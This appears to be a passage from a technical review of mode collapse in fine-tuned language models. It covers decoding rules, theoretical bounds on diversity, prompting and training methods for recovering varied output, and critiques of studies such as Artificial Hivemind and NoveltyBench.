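To estimate how much diversity the order problem removes, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built a filter that kept only the tokens they had labelled valid. The filter is unusable in practice because it requires generating and judging a response for every candidate token. They applied it to the first two tokens of a response and let the model continue normally. For the other rules, they tried many combinations of temperature and cutoff and reported the best diversity among those with a validity of at least 0.8.

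| Rule | Embedding distance | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter on two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No truncation | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The perfect filter raised embedding distance by about a fifth over the best ordinary rule, even though it controlled only two tokens. The model can evidently write more varied stories than the usual settings produce. Top-p gave no improvement over temperature alone.

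The size of this difference is uncertain for two reasons. First, the reported spread of each embedding score is between 0.11 and 0.15, larger than the gap between the perfect filter and top-k. Second, some of the gain could come from fixing the shape of the distribution as well as correcting the order. The researchers seem to have picked the first token uniformly from 1,000 valid candidates, which would also remove the model's strong preference for a few of them.

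### How small losses add up under truncation

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the order problem can become severe over a long response. They treat the precision of a whole response as the product of the average precisions at each step, and do the same for recall. Taking negative logarithms turns these products into sums, so the precision and recall losses from each step add up.

Call a step hard if keeping its precision loss at or below $\eta$ always costs a recall loss of at least $\rho$. If a response has at least $m$ hard steps and its validity must be at least $1-\delta$, the share of valid responses that remain possible satisfies

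$$\text{Recall} \le \exp\left(-\rho\left(m - \frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)_+\right)$$

The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. For example, a required validity of 90% allows a total precision loss of about 0.105. If $\eta$ is 0.01, at most ten steps can have a larger loss than that. So if there are 100 hard steps, at least 90 must exclude nearly every invalid token. If each of those steps has a recall loss of 0.05, which rules out about 5% of the remaining valid responses, only about 1% of all valid responses are still possible at the end.

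The proof of this result assumes that the decoder picks uniformly among the tokens it keeps. Real decoders usually give less likely tokens less weight, so they can keep some bad tokens and still rarely choose them. Their output may therefore be valid much more often than this calculation suggests. The proof also assumes that a response has many hard steps. The experiments found a trade-off over three consecutive tokens, but they didn't count the hard steps in a complete story.

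### Random digits and US states

The shape problem is easier to study when researchers can list every valid answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models for short sequences of random digits and, in a separate test, for a random US state. Three digits give 1,000 valid sequences, which should all be equally likely, so the researchers could calculate validity and diversity exactly at each temperature instead of estimating them from samples.

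With Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a few three-digit sequences were orders of magnitude more likely than most of the others. Raising the temperature made the probabilities of the valid sequences more even, but invalid output grew faster. The same gain in evenness brought more invalid output as the sequences went from two to four digits, and more still when the digits had to satisfy a condition on their sum.

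A second proof describes this pattern under simpler conditions. It assumes that all valid responses have the same length and that the number of valid tokens at a position is the same whatever came before. It also assumes that the valid tokens are always at the top of the ranking, so there is no order problem, and that each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one above it. Let $v_t$ be the number of valid tokens at position $t$. If validity is at least $1-\epsilon$, then the diversity score, Div, satisfies

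$$\text{Div} \le \exp\left(-\sum_t \big[\ln v_t - H_{v_t}(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon})\big]\right)$$

Here $H_v(a)$ is the entropy of a distribution over $v$ tokens whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{-ai/v}$, where $i$ runs from 0 to $v-1$. The expression in square brackets is the entropy lost at one step compared with a uniform choice among the valid tokens. High validity requires the probabilities to drop quickly so that invalid tokens get little probability, but this also makes the probabilities of the valid tokens uneven.

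With ten valid tokens at every step, the formula gives these upper limits on diversity:

| Required validity | 1 step | 3 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 56% | 2% |
| 99% | 56% | 18% | 0.001% |

As the required validity approaches 100%, each step with at least two valid tokens costs at least half of the diversity.

These limits apply to temperature alone. Under the proof's assumptions, if a decoder were given the number of valid tokens, say ten, it could keep only those ten and raise the temperature until they were almost equally likely. Its output would then have perfect validity and nearly perfect diversity. The main difficulty is determining how many tokens to keep.

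In the test with US states, the researchers gave a decoder the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, keeping that many of the most likely tokens gave full validity and full diversity at the best temperature. Top-k, top-p and min-p all did worse, even with tuned settings, because none could find the right cutoff at every step. In this case the model ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, so a better decoding rule could recover all the missing diversity.

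The same method worked less well for random digits on that model. Across four model families, its scores were often nearly perfect for unrestricted digits but fell well short when the digits had to satisfy the condition on their sum. Under that condition, whether a digit is valid depends on the earlier ones, and the models evidently didn't rank valid digits above invalid ones, which a better cutoff can't fix.

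### Whether fine-tuning causes the limits

Most of these exact tests used fine-tuned models, so they can't show that fine-tuning created the problems. Banayeeanzade and colleagues included some base models in their comparison of model sizes, but they leave the effects of pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning and safety training to future work. Base models may also rank good tokens below bad ones, since Holtzman and colleagues found an unreliable tail in GPT-2, which predates current fine-tuning methods.

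The US-state test would be a good way to find out, because the Olmo 3 checkpoints are public and researchers could calculate each one's probabilities for all 50 states. They could then compare the best diversity each checkpoint reaches at, say, 95% validity, first with temperature alone and then with the correct number of tokens kept at each step. If a fine-tuned checkpoint matched its base model only with the correct cutoff, fine-tuning would have changed the shape of the distribution but left the states ranked above everything else. If it still fell short, the ranking would be the more likely cause, and recovering the missing answers would require something other than temperature and truncation.

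## Recovering diversity by prompting, by mixing models and by different training

Changing the prompt or the weights may recover answers that adjusting temperature and truncation can't. If a prompt restores the missing variety, the weights still encode it, and fine-tuning has only changed the model's default behavior. Fine-tuning has probably changed more than that if only new weights restore the variety, though an untried prompt might still work.

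### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a prompting method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several responses and the probability of each. For example, a user who wants a short story about a bear asks for five stories with their probabilities and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. The researchers argue that a collapsed model returns its most likely joke when asked for one joke, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, it returns something close to the distribution it learned in pretraining.

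In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the average embedding distance between responses was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with verbalized sampling as with a direct request. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also compared checkpoints of Tulu 3, an openly released 70-billion-parameter model, on poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, the model showed 24% of the base model's diversity with direct requests and 67% with verbalized sampling, so it could still produce much of the diversity that DPO seemed to remove.

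A list of answers is not the same as a set of independent samples, however. When a model writes a list, each answer depends on the ones before it, so the model can avoid repeating itself:

$$y_i \sim \pi(y \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad y_i \sim \pi(y \mid x)$$

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' creative-writing scores pool 30 responses from lists of five, so they combine variety within lists with variety between them. Suppose a model answers every request for five jokes with the same list of five unrelated jokes. Six requests give 30 responses, in which 360 of the 435 pairs differ, so the mean distance is 0.83. A model that told one joke at a time, choosing at random with equal probability among the same five, would average 0.80. The fixed list scores higher even though it involves no chance, and a user who reads only the first joke would see the same one every time.

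It is also unclear how much the probabilities add to a plain request for a list. In their human study, people rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list gives nearly all of the improvement, but for stories it gives almost none. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

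Both kinds of list lowered writing quality somewhat, but larger models lost less quality and gained more diversity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Verbalized sampling gave better combinations of diversity and quality on poems than direct requests or plain lists, so it does more than substitute for a higher temperature.

To test whether the added variety was useful, they had models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each prompt, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% without this training. It fell to 30.6% with the repetitive problems from direct requests, and rose to 34.3% with problems from plain lists and 36.1% with those from verbalized sampling.

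One method that keeps the samples independent is to sample a plan before writing each response. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a version in which one call samples a plan at temperature 1.2 and a second call writes the response at the default temperature. The extra randomness can then change the idea without making the sentences less coherent.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that no prompt they tried made instruction-tuned models' stories as diverse as the base models'. They tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and asked for stories directly, with a planning step, or several at a time with an instruction to vary them. Another language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other features, and the diversity score was the average entropy of the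 labels. Asking for several stories at a time did raise the score.

With direct requests, larger instruction-tuned models produced less varied text than smaller ones, while larger base models produced more varied text. This is compatible with Zhang, Yu and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from verbalized sampling, since larger models may have more hidden variety to recover.

### Reasoning in other languages

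Models that write out their reasoning can also be prompted through that text. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) made models reason in different languages but answer in English. To do this, they began the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language, and began the answer with an English phrase. They drew 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from NoveltyBench at temperature 0.6 and used a classifier to count how many were meaningfully different.

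With Qwen3-8B, reasoning in English gave an average of 4.3 different answers out of 15. The other 14 languages averaged 5.4, with Hebrew the highest at 6.2. Taking one answer from each of the 15 languages gave 6.6. The model wrote each answer without seeing the others, so the gain over English doesn't come from avoiding earlier answers. About half of the gain appears when the model reasons in a single non-English language. The other half comes from differences between languages, much as rewording a question can change the answer.

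Quality usually fell only slightly. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o mini gave Qwen3-8B's answers 96.8 when the model reasoned in English and 95.8 on average when it reasoned in the other languages. But with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, reasoning in Hebrew lowered the score from 95.8 to 89.2, so some of the added variety in those answers may be errors.

Xu and Zhang also varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 on Qwen3-8B. Mixing languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much diversity as English reasoning at 2.0, and raising the temperature increased diversity further. This comparison matches the two methods only on diversity, and comparing them at equal quality would be more useful for choosing between them.

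The languages whose internal representations were farthest from English gave the most different answers, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 across the four models. Xu and Zhang attribute this to sampling from different regions of the model's "thinking space". Another possibility is that fine-tuning used less text in languages such as Hebrew and Tagalog, and so narrowed the model's behaviour less in those languages.

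### A narrow default and a lost ability

A model that always gives the same kind of answer may still be able to give another when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which responses to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective, from in-context steerability, the ability to express a particular perspective when the prompt explicitly asks for it.

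A model that names Valparaíso almost every time someone asks for a random city has a narrow default. It is still steerable as long as it names an African city when the prompt asks for one. Steerability doesn't guarantee variety, though, because the model could answer every such prompt with Nairobi.

To see how training affects the two properties, Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They used SFT to train separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour each side of six value dimensions. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out.

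As training continued, the models also got worse at following an instruction to take the other side. By the end, Llama 3.1 almost never passed a test that required it to follow instructions for both sides of a question. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and models lost more steerability when the KL penalty was weaker.

When steering failed, the model might have refused to take the other side, or it might no longer have known which action matched the instruction. Dierking and colleagues checked by asking which of the two actions expressed a given value. The models mostly failed this test on the same questions where steering failed, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures.

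They then briefly fine-tuned the final Llama 3.1 models on recognition questions covering both sides. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their one-sided defaults. The quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the ability hard to reach but hadn't erased it. So when a plain instruction fails, brief further training may still recover the missing behaviour.

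The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the recovery could be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. The multiple-choice test also overstates the loss. Some models that no longer chose the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too. The training was deliberately one-sided, so these results don't show how much steerability ordinary chat models have lost.

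### Combining the model with its base model

When the base model is available, a decoder can use both models at every step. Peeperkorn and colleagues call their version conformative decoding. It first truncates the fine-tuned model's distribution with top-p, then scores each remaining token with a weighted sum of log-probabilities:

$$s(y_t) = \gamma \ln p_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + (1-\gamma) \ln p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

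The softmax of these scores gives the new distribution. At $\gamma = 1$ it is the fine-tuned model's truncated distribution, and lower values move it towards the base model's. (Peeperkorn and colleagues write that a higher $\gamma$ would increase diversity, which is the wrong way round for this formula.)

In the earlier city example, fine-tuning raised Valparaíso's probability from 0.6 to 0.97 and left the other three cities at 0.01 each. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and no truncation, the mixture gives the four cities probabilities of 0.88, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, and the effective number rises from 1.2 to 1.6. But the method can add variety only when more than one of the fine-tuned model's options survives truncation, and with top-p at 0.95 only Valparaíso does.

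On the story-writing task, with top-p at 0.95 and $\gamma$ at 0.5, the method raised diversity within prompts for four of the five model families. For Llama 3.1 8B it did not, and diversity of wording fell. Recall, the share of human stories within the range of the model's stories, rose for all five, and precision held steady. Peeperkorn and colleagues describe the gains as modest. They tested only one sampling setting, so it isn't clear whether a higher temperature or looser truncation would have done as well without running two models.

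Another approach is to replace one continuous block of the fine-tuned model's layers with the corresponding layers from the base model, as Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) do in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*. To choose the block, they ask the model with each replacement for random digits and letters within a given range, such as a number from 0 to 5. They pick the block that gives the highest entropy over valid answers while keeping the average probability on valid answers at 90% or more of the fine-tuned model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, they chose layers 12 to 17, counting from 0.

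The hybrid models were then tested on 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, with 128 answers to each. This table gives coverage, the share of known correct answers that appeared at least once, and precision, the share of responses that were correct:

| Method | Llama coverage | Llama precision | Gemma coverage | Gemma precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, temperature 1 | 20.4% | 98.6% | 9.6% | 99.4% |
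| Fine-tuned model, temperature 1.5 | 32.9% | 98.2% | 16.7% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, verbalized sampling | 36.5% | 95.4% | 19.2% | 92.6% |
| Restored layers, temperature 1 | 46.1% | 96.8% | 30.7% | 97.8% |
| Restored layers, temperature 1.5 | 61.7% | 94.7% | 50.6% | 97.8% |
| Restored layers, verbalized sampling | 64.3% | 92.4% | 36.3% | 91.9% |

Restoring layers worked better than temperature 1.5 or verbalized sampling, and combining it with one of them worked better still. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network barely changed coverage, so the choice of layers matters. But the fine-tuned models at temperature 1.5 were more precise than the hybrids at temperature 1. The fine-tuned models could have been sampled at a higher temperature before losing as much precision as the hybrids, so these results don't show that restoring layers recovers answers that a higher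 temperature can't.

In creative writing, Zhang, Wang and Soh report an average gain of 42.5% in embedding distance and a loss of 2.1% in judged quality across three models. For the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, each method has the same diversity score for poems as for stories, to three decimal places. This looks like a copying error, and it affects the 42.5%. The block restored in Qwen, layers 12 to 27, is the last 16 of its 28 layers, so a control that restored the last 16 layers should have been the same model. However, the control's precision was 69.5% instead of 97.8%.

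Their largest gains, on grade-school mathematics, are also hard to interpret because the test included only problems that the fine-tuned model had failed with greedy decoding. Restoring layers raised Gemma's chance of solving such a problem in 64 attempts from 26% to 84%. Selecting problems that one model fails favours any altered version of that model, so a test on all the problems would be fairer.

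### Supervised fine-tuning that keeps the choice of subject

Some methods try to prevent the loss during SFT. A simple one adds a bonus for entropy to the usual loss:

$$-\ln p(y \mid x) - \lambda H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Springer and colleagues place *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* among methods of this general kind, and object that such methods don't distinguish which properties of a distribution to preserve. In the simple version above, if Nairobi is the recorded answer among four cities and $\lambda$ is 1, the optimum gives Nairobi about 62% and each other option about 12.5%, whatever the base model preferred and even if one of those options were nonsense.

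Their own method, annotation-anchored training, separates the choice of what to write about from the writing itself:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $z$ is a short list of tags, such as a topic, a place and some names. $R$ is the distribution of tags for a prompt, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses given the prompt and tags. Ordinary SFT moves both distributions closer to the training data. If the data covers few subjects, the model learns to choose from few subjects.

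In annotation-anchored training, a language model first adds tags to the pretraining text, so that the base model learns to predict varied tags before each passage. During SFT, each example contains a prompt, tags and a response, but the loss covers only the response:

$$-\ln p(y \mid x, z)$$

Training therefore improves how the model writes about a given subject without directly teaching it which subjects to choose. In use, the model writes its own tags and then a response that matches them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies a related idea in reinforcement learning, where explicit mode tokens determine which kind of response the model gives.

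Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and measured the entropy of story features as before. "Gap closed" is the share of the difference between the base model and ordinary SFT that their method recovered.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
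| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper emphasizes the 85%, which is the best of the three results. At 2.5 billion parameters, the method's average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT. At temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1, the method produced more varied stories of similar judged quality. Above a certain temperature, ordinary SFT lost quality without gaining diversity, so raising the temperature further would not have made it as diverse as the method.

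When the 2.5-billion-parameter model skipped the tags and answered directly, its score dropped from 8.30 to 7.01, close to that of ordinary SFT. The same weights produce varied or narrow stories depending on whether the model first picks a subject. At 1 billion parameters, adding the tags only during SFT gave a score of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method, which also includes them in pretraining. Developers therefore can't apply the full method to an existing base model without further pretraining, and nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale of current commercial models.

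In the same paper, Springer and colleagues tested whether narrow training data causes narrow output. They made sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics evenly. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the model's stories followed the variety in the data. With annotation-anchored training, it depended much less on the data. This is stronger evidence than comparing the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3, which also differ in many other ways.

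### Reinforcement learning towards a chosen mix of views

On contested questions, developers may want to decide how often each view appears. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the RLHF objective for this purpose. With $\beta$ as the weight of the usual KL penalty and $\kappa$ as the weight of the new one, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

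Here $p_\pi$ is the distribution of views in the model's responses, and $q$ is the distribution the developer wants. (The paper writes the two weights as inverses, so its own $\beta$ has the opposite effect.) At the optimum, the share of view $s$ is a compromise between the target and what RLHF alone would give:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \beta}$$

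The new penalty has to be much stronger than the old one to have a useful effect. In the earlier example, 70% of people preferred A to B, and RLHF alone with $\beta$ at 0.05 made A about 23 million times as likely as B. Adding the new penalty with a 70–30 target and $\kappa$ at 0.05 would still leave A about 7,300 times as likely. Raising $\kappa$ to 1 would bring the model's split between A and B to roughly 83–17, and raising it to 10 would bring it to 72–28.

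The new penalty changes only the mix of views. Among responses that express the same view, the relative probabilities stay as RLHF left them, so a model could match the target and still write the same essay every time it expresses a given view.

Estimating the mix of views for every prompt would take many samples, so Dierking and colleagues pool responses to all prompts that touch on the same value. A language model rates where each response stands on that value, and training pushes the pooled ratings towards the target. In a preliminary test with a Llama 3 8B model, the method moved the views expressed on one value closer to the target while training favoured one side of another value.

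Pooling encourages diversity across prompts, but not necessarily among repeated answers to the same prompt. A model could reach a 50–50 target by always taking one side on half the prompts and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural because it controls how often each view appears across everyone's questions. But a person who repeatedly asked a model like that one contested question would get the same side every time.

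## When a fine-tuned model can be said to have collapsed

People often claim both that a model has collapsed and that fine-tuning caused the collapse, but the second claim needs different evidence from the first. An influential early post about mode collapse in language models was largely right about the collapse but partly wrong about its cause.

### The case of text-davinci-002

janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. When janus, a pseudonymous researcher, asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying in nearly the same words that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The replies from davinci varied much more.

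This example is not a very good test because the question has a right answer, so a model that answered "yes" every time would be fine. Random numbers make a better test. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the fine-tuned text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Across several such prompts, text-davinci-002 gave its most likely number a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% under an even spread.

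Some people suggested to janus that fine-tuning had only lowered the effective temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the answer about bugs. At 1.9, the text stayed close to the usual reply until a nonsense token made the rest incoherent. The fine-tuned model's ranking of the numbers also seemed unrelated to davinci's. If that impression is right, no change in temperature could turn one distribution into the other.

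Changing the format of the prompt worked better. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution of numbers than davinci did. So the narrowness depended partly on the prompt, as it did when Yun and colleagues later tested chat templates.

The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but OpenAI had not trained the model, text-davinci-002, with RLHF. Many people had assumed that it was the RLHF model from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. Later that month, janus corrected the error in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI then described the actual method, FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

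Human preferences still influenced the model, because labelers chose which outputs it would learn from. If they gave top marks mostly to cautious, even-handed replies, ordinary SFT would teach the model to write such replies without reinforcement learning. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and in some cases higher entropy in RLHF models than in base models. The post described its experiments as preliminary.

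Samples from a fine-tuned model and its base model can show that fine-tuning changed the distribution, but not which kind of fine-tuning did it. Both RLHF and SFT on selected outputs can produce a confident stock reply. RLHF also seemed to explain the observation so well that, as janus later wrote, the explanation became an unquestioned assumption. (Even the comparison with davinci was slightly off. janus thought the fine-tuned model had probably started from a different one, code-davinci-002, although its random numbers were very similar to davinci's.)

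### What the claim requires

To show that a model has collapsed, a researcher needs prompts with many acceptable answers and several responses to each prompt. The number of responses limits how strong the conclusion can be. If 50 independent requests all return the same answer, the model is unlikely to give a different answer more than about 6% of the time. With only 10 identical answers, that limit rises to about 26%.

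The researcher also needs a score that compares meanings, a quality bar, and a range of sampling settings that includes temperature 1 without truncation.

Per-prompt and across-prompt scores separate two kinds of collapse. text-davinci-002 had different stock replies for different questions, which is collapse within prompts. janus contrasts this with Paul Christiano's anecdote from his time at OpenAI, where researchers had trained a model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment. It ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it was continuing. A per-prompt score alone couldn't distinguish that model from text-davinci-002.

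To attribute a model's low diversity to fine-tuning, a researcher needs the same measurements on the base model it was tuned from. Attributing it to one stage of fine-tuning requires measuring the checkpoint from just before that stage. That comparison alone can't show that a method such as RLHF is responsible, because the dataset used in that stage could also be the cause. The cleanest test would apply two methods to the same checkpoint, with data as similar as possible.

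None of the experiments on separate stages fully meets the standard. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity within and across prompts but had no scores for the base model. The Olmo 3 study included the base model but sampled its fine-tuned checkpoints at only one setting.

### Similar answers from many models

The best-known recent claim of collapse comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and their main results cover 25 models. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity among the responses was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

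The main sampling setting was temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, which the paper calls "maximally aggressive sampling", though top-p at 0.9 may have caused some of the repetition. A second run used temperature 2 with min-p at 0.1. If the software applies temperature first, this setting keeps any token at least a hundredth as likely as the top one, so it is much more permissive. The paper reports that even with this setting, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

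Jiang and colleagues did not test base models, which they leave to future work. They also write that they did not study quality or establish what causes the similarity. Their results are therefore evidence about how current chat models behave. Base models trained on much the same web text might also resemble each other.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The only one in the original paper is the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline in the same data by comparing responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20%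 to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8.

By this comparison, much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same request in the same general style. Some excess repetition remains, since the 61.2% is still two to three times the rate for different ideas. That ratio is rough because the different-idea pairs came from a pool of 43 models, while the 61.2% describes responses from single models. The 61.2% figure may also count averages per request, as the paper's main results do, rather than individual pairs.

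The two papers also differ over the request "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the responses in two dimensions and saw two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to, both in responses that the original team shared and in new ones from 15 mostly newer models:

| | Shared responses (43 models) | New responses (15 models) |
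|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 2,150 | 750 |
| Mention a river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Mention weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |

These labels refute the description of two clusters, but they are hardly evidence against collapse. If one metaphor appears in 80% to 90% of responses, the responses are, if anything, more concentrated than they would be in two clusters of similar size. The effective number of metaphors in the new responses was 6.2, but much of that came from responses that listed several options. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, it was only 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't dispute the concentration.

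They do show that time was a favourable choice of topic, since responses about it were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so constantly may be copying human habits. Neither team has the human responses needed to settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

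Rewording the prompt to ask for startling imagery, or to tell the model to avoid the obvious metaphor, helped somewhat. Among responses that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant.

The critique also includes something close to an across-prompt score. Responses by one model to different requests had a similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for responses by different models to different requests. This shows no sign of a model returning to one subject whatever the request, like the one that kept writing about weddings. However, an encoder that responds mostly to topic could miss repeated phrases.

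### Models compared with people

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected human answers in *NoveltyBench*. Their benchmark has 1,000 prompts from real conversations and 100 they chose themselves, such as a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die or name a capital city in Africa. They sampled ten responses per prompt from 20 fine-tuned models at temperature 1, then used a classifier to group responses a user would find interchangeable. Its labels matched human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs.

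They also calculated a utility score with a maximum of 10. A reward model rates each new answer for quality, repeated answers count for nothing, and later answers count for less. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2. These are some of the results:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
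| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model would have ranked first on variety alone, but its utility was well below that of Gemma 2 2B, so many of its answers were evidently poor.

For the human comparison, the researchers themselves wrote eight answers to each of the 100 chosen prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of most models. They expect the general public's answers to be more varied still, since everyone involved worked or studied at one institution.

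However, the comparison sets several people against one model. A single person asked eight times for the best car of 2023 would presumably keep giving the same answer. A group is the right comparison if the concern is that millions of people will get the same answer from one model, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model's behaviour is abnormal for a single speaker. The number of different answers also depends on how many are collected. A fair 20-sided die gives an average of 8.0 different results in ten rolls, but only 6.7 in eight.

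Zhang and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell from their scores what fine-tuning changed. They found that larger models within a family were often less varied, but models of different sizes also differ in what they learned in pretraining. The scores are mostly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Xu and Zhang's newer results on the benchmark's questions aren't comparable with these scores, because Xu and Zhang drew 15 answers at temperature 0.6.

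### Models compared with web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of factual claims that 27 models made about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They used 200 differently worded requests for each topic and had another language model split the responses into about 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that entailed each other and calculated the effective number of claims per topic.

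A small sample may capture nearly everything a repetitive model would say about a topic but miss much of what a varied model would say. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how complete each sample was and cut down the larger ones until all were equally complete.

The average diversity score was 3,110 for the top 40 pages from a Google search and 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was 15.7% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's press announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied. "At least" is fair because the search sample was less complete than the others, so the true gap is probably larger.

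The study's total of 1.7 million responses matches one response to each wording from each model, with and without access to search results. The score therefore measures variety across paraphrases, not per-prompt diversity. It describes what many people would see if they each asked about a topic in their own words.

Newer models scored higher than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 and Gemma 3 made the largest gains from one generation to the next. This is evidence against the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform, at least in the claims they make. It doesn't show that fine-tuning has improved, because pretraining changed between generations too. If newer models also write longer answers, they may score higher simply because longer answers more often include facts beyond the most obvious ones.

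Giving the models search results raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. The weights were the same, so a low score without search doesn't show the limit of what a model can produce. The score also counts false claims, and Wright and colleagues note that diversity should be considered together with factuality. Smaller models scored higher than larger ones, but some of their extra variety could be errors.

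### The four cases against the standard

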